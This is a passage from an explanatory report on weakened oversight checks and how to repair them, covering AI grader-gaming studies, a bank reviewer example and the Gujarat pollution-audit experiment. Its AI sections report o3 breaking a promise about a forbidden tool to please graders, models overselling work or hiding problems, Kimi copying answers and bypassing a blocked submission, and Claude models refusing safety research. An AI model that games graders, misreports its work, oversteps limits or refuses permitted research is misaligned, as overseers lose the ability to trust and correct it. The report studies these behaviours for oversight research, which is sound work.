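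In both cases the other authority, here OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than the leadership. The comparison is needed because training on documents about honesty may make a model more honest regardless of who is supposed to want honesty.

The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example, a model sided with users because it reasoned that the test's graders would reward this.

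Researchers applied the method to saved copies of o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
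| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later copy was therefore more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. An ordinary honesty test could have made the later copy look like the better model.

During training, the gap also tended to grow on harmless matters of programming style, where the documents gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. The gap changed little when the documents gave opposite preferences to two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Training apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

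The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. The gap on one matter of style averaged 33 points for an ordinary open model and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit loopholes in its tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each model favoured in a set of short programming tasks.

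These are good checks, but the o3 results come from unfinished versions of the model, so they don't show how often a released model would break a promise. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The second kind would worry an investigator more, because it might stop cooperating once graders had no power over it.

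Reading the chain of thought would have missed part of the problem. In a separate set of tests, two copies of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please them in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of runs the model acted to please a grader without mentioning one.

### A search for sabotage

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating models for misalignment*, which looked directly for sabotage by models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with such research, citing concerns about its direction and scope or about taking part in their own training.

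Frequent refusals could slow safety research, but researchers can see when a model refuses and give the work to someone else. The refusals may also have an innocent cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that Anthropic looked into similar refusals and thought the model might have mistaken the requests for attempts to trick it.

The finding about sabotage applies only to the situations the Institute tested. Both Claude models could distinguish tests from real use when the researchers asked them to, so they might have behaved differently outside a test.

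### Work that looks better than it is

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described behaviour more ordinary than sabotage. He argued that AI models often oversell their work, leave out problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He called this apparent-success-seeking, and found it mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

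Greenblatt suspects the models' behaviour comes from a mix of habits that earned high scores in training, because graders of hard-to-check work reward what looks complete. He doesn't think the models are scheming. When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, although a model trying to sabotage the work would have had a reason to lie.

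The habit can still weaken a check. Greenblatt often had one AI model review another's work, and found that a persuasive write-up could convince the reviewer that the work was done. Some reviewers missed cheating even when he had told them what kind to look for. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a good review was a surprisingly poor sign of real progress. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that training small models on approval made their wrong answers harder for people to spot.

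His evidence is mainly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he acknowledges that he uses them for unusually hard tasks with little supervision. He gives no error rates, so we can't tell from his account how common the problem is in ordinary use. He thought it about 70% likely that this behaviour would be much reduced within a year, but expected something similar to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

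The main reply is that the models may lack the ability to do better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers it unclear whether apparent-success-seeking reflects bad motives or limited skill, and doubts that anyone can tell from a single run. In one case it describes, Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve another model's general maths ability, but often just copied in the answers to the practice problems. When the researchers made Kimi write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement.

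Another of the essay's cases seems more like laziness. Kimi had to submit a small change to a program, but hundreds of existing faults could block the submission. In 13% of runs it bypassed the block instead of fixing the faults, and it did this less often when there were fewer to fix. When asked what somebody else should do, it never recommended leaving the faults unfixed. But when it could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it didn't hide more after taking a shortcut.

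A developer could learn more by varying who a model is told will read its report. The developer could give the model the same impossible task many times, saying in half the runs that an engineer will repeat every step and in the other half that a manager will read only the summary. A model that overlooks problems should omit them equally often in both. The developer would need about 290 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of reports that omit problems.

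### Decline, gaming or neither

The three kinds of conduct fit some of these findings better than others.

| Finding | Closest fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1 fails the maths test | Neither decline nor gaming | It mostly misunderstood the request |
| R1 hides the rigged test | Sabotage, on a small scale | Its answer helped to keep a broken check from being repaired |
| Kimi reads the answer file | Gaming | It wanted a correct answer and could recognise the method as illegitimate |
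| o3 breaks its promise | Gaming | It followed the reward despite an explicit promise |
| Claude models refuse safety research | Neither decline nor gaming | They refused openly |
| Models oversell work or omit problems | Between decline and gaming | They can often report the truth when asked, but there is little sign that they plan to hide it |

Whether overselling counts as error or intent also depends on whose conduct the investigator is judging. The developer wanted good work but rewarded work that looked good, and the resulting reports are harder to review. The developer did not intend to weaken oversight, even if the model is gaming its grader.

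## Repairing a weakened check

Suppose the bank now knows that its reviewers catch 40% of faults instead of 80%, that the target for closed files is the main cause, and that nobody wanted forgeries to get through. It has six possible repairs and can combine most of them.

| Repair | Suits | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the target | Checks where a missed fault does great harm | Slower work | Old habits persist |
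| Add a measure of the check's quality | Checks that an investigator can test with seeded faults | Preparing and removing the faults | People learn to pass the test |
| Fund and staff the check separately | Checks that slow down the team that pays for them | More staff | The new staff grow close to the people they check, or lack the power to act |
| Keep some measures out of the reward | Targets that have to stay | Figures that managers can't use to judge anyone | A manager uses them anyway |
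| Vary the tests unpredictably | Checks that people can prepare for | Results that are harder to compare over time | Word gets out |
| Cap the target | Targets that do good up to a point | Some real gains | The cap is in the wrong place |

### Weighing the repairs

Dropping the target is the simplest repair, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports it when the unmeasured work is vital. But targets can do good, as they did for hospital waits in England. Dropping one may also not be enough. Schedulers at Veterans Affairs were still entering wrong dates two years after the waiting-time goal was removed from their contracts, so the bank would probably have to retrain its reviewers too. A lone reviewer who slows down will leave most of the day's files unread.

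More reviewers would solve that, but they cost money. By the earlier formula, one reviewer who reads all 48 files in a day misses about 0.58 faults. Two reviewers have 20 minutes for each file and miss about 0.35, and four have 40 minutes and miss about 0.13. If a reviewer costs £200 a day, the second reviewer costs about £870 per extra fault caught, and the third and fourth together cost about £1,790 per extra fault. The money should come from outside the lending team's budget, because a team with a target for closed files will want to borrow the extra reviewers whenever it is busy.

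Adding a quality measure lets the bank keep its target, but a small penalty for missed faults may change nothing. Suppose a reviewer earns £1 for each file he closes, one file in 100 contains a seeded fault, and he loses a fixed sum for each fault he misses. Reading each file for 20 minutes pays him more than reading it for ten only if the penalty is above about £118. Reading for 40 minutes pays more than reading for 20 only if the penalty is above about £167.

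A penalty that large also gives him a strong reason to learn what seeded forgeries look like, and the quality measure then becomes the next target. The bank can watch for this by keeping a second batch of seeded faults out of the pay formula. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of how reviewers behave amount to workplace surveillance and are also subject to Goodhart's law. If the bank rewards long reading times, for example, a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

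A cap would give the reviewer no credit beyond, say, 24 files a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a similar limit for people who approve the actions of AI agents. The organisation sets a maximum load for each reviewer, and if requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. A cap removes the reason to rush to a 25th file, but it doesn't make anyone read the first 24 properly, since the bank's reviewer could still spend ten minutes on each and finish in four hours.

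### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested several of these repairs together. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so they were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

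The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
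- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Nobody had told the auditors that this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay or go to the regulator. These visits gave the researchers an unrewarded measure for both groups.

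| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit, and "dust" means fine particles from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. The cluster in the auditors' reports was absent from the repeat readings. It would have appeared in both if plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply.

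The researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research centre behind the trial, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

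Better audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of plants within the limits barely changed. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

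### Were the auditors gaming?

The auditors' earlier underreporting was deliberate rather than a case of unintended decline. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so they evidently knew how to take accurate readings.

Much of the false reporting looks like gaming. Some plants were far cleaner than their auditors reported, so those auditors had no pollution to hide. They probably wrote down a figure just inside the limit because inventing one was cheaper than measuring. Plants needed an audit report to avoid closure, and auditors sold them one. The regulator thought the audits useless and mostly reviewed them as a formality, so auditors would have kept selling these reports even if inspectors had discovered the true figures.

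When an auditor knew that a plant was over the limit and reported otherwise to keep the client, this was closer to sabotage, because the client needed the regulator not to find out. The readings aren't enough to tell how often this happened, because an auditor who never took a sample may not have known whether the plant was over the limit.

### What the package can't separate

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of the four parts would have split the plants into 16 groups of only about 30 each. Some parts would also make little sense alone. Repeat visits, for example, help less if plants can still choose the most lenient auditor.

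Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump under the old system. That suggests the bonus mattered, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the figures, and the new system raised the average fee by only 21,000. Without repeat visits, auditors would still have made more money by inventing them.

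Auditors could also game the bonus itself. The formula averaged the differences between the two sets of readings, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. An auditor who reported one water pollutant too low and another too high by the same amount would have scored as perfectly accurate. There is no sign that anyone tried this in the one year the bonus ran, but a permanent scheme would give auditors time to discover it.

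The researchers tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random.

### Making one agent responsible for the whole job

Separate staff are less useful if each assumes that somebody else is looking for the fault. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in teams of AI agents. The study gave the same programming jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, made up of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

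In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had favoured.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two less capable models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a task from how its model behaves alone, or from how the team behaves on one other task.

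The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each programmer looked after its own part of the program, a literal case of local optimisation. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility.

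Averaged across the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage in the sepsis task. This advantage shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, discovering and fixing. That is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which teams tested their programs. In the news task, these behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one model.

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
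|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer as safety lead, with power to change any file | 26 points |
| Specification and safety lead together | 32 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The safety lead worked largely by restoring the testing and fixing. The specification didn't make teams test more, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. In the news task, the safety lead and the specification together brought four of the five models close to the single agent's score and left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short.

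All the models were Anthropic's, so other developers' models may respond differently. A higher score is also not always better, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case at great expense. Even so, the result suggests a simple repair that an organisation could try before adding another layer of review. It could make one person or agent responsible for the whole job and give them the power to fix what they find.

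### Supports for human reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help people who oversee AI agents. Researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

| Support | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Experiments show less over-reliance on AI |
| Planted errors | A missed error leads to a break or retraining | Airports and hospitals have used them to measure catch rates |
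| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers alternate between work with and without AI | Older studies of attention and of people monitoring automated systems |
| No output targets | Managers reward careful review instead of volume | Patent examiners did better work with more time, but without AI |
| Tracking requests for evidence | A warning if a reviewer stops asking questions as the stakes rise | None yet, as this is a new proposal |

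In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested friction on 214 people reviewing an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse.

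Participants thought changing a step was the more helpful exercise, though it was less effective. Ghosh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which people often found the most effective kinds of friction frustrating. An organisation should therefore choose supports by their effect on the catch rate, not by how much reviewers like them.

These experiments differ somewhat from real oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures. Giving people more information doesn't reliably help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people given a detailed record of an agent's steps still missed small errors with large effects.

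Asking for approval more often can make oversight worse. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees only the riskiest 20, including eight of the dangerous ones, might catch 90% of those eight, or about seven. If the reviewer has to approve all 300 and tiredness cuts the catch rate to 40%, they catch only four. These figures are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. Nobody has yet confirmed it with human reviewers approving an agent's actions.

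### Verifying the repair

Before the bank changes anything, it should measure a baseline catch rate with seeded faults. If it chose a branch for repair because of a poor test result, it needs a new test for the baseline. Suppose 20 branches all catch 70% of faults, and the bank tests each with 30 seeded faults. By chance, the worst branch will score about 54%. It will probably score about 70% on a second test even if the repair did nothing, and the bank could credit the repair for the improvement.

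The bank should also write down what result would count as failure. With 100 new seeded faults, it might decide that the repair has failed if reviewers find fewer than 70. If their true catch rate is back to 80%, the repair has less than a 1% chance of failing this test by bad luck. If the rate is only 60%, the repair has about a 2% chance of passing. With 30 faults and a pass mark of 21, those chances rise to about 6% and 18%.

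One test soon after the repair isn't enough, because people need time to learn how to game a new system. In New Zealand's emergency departments, gaming intensified after the first 18 months. The bank could test after three months and again after two years, with the dates fixed in advance but hidden from the reviewers. If it repairs the check in some branches later than in others, it can use the later branches to see whether catch rates would have risen anyway.

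The tester should have no stake in the result. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings could not audit the plants in the study. Duflo and colleagues warn that such testers might still begin to collude with auditors over time, so the bank should change its testers occasionally. J-PAL's account of Gujarat's statewide scheme reports no later test of the auditors' accuracy, so the strongest evidence for the reform still comes from its first two years.

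The bank also needs to agree what it will do if the repair fails. If reviewers find only 66 of the 100 faults, it might hold back each large loan until a second person has read its file, then try another repair and test it with a new batch.
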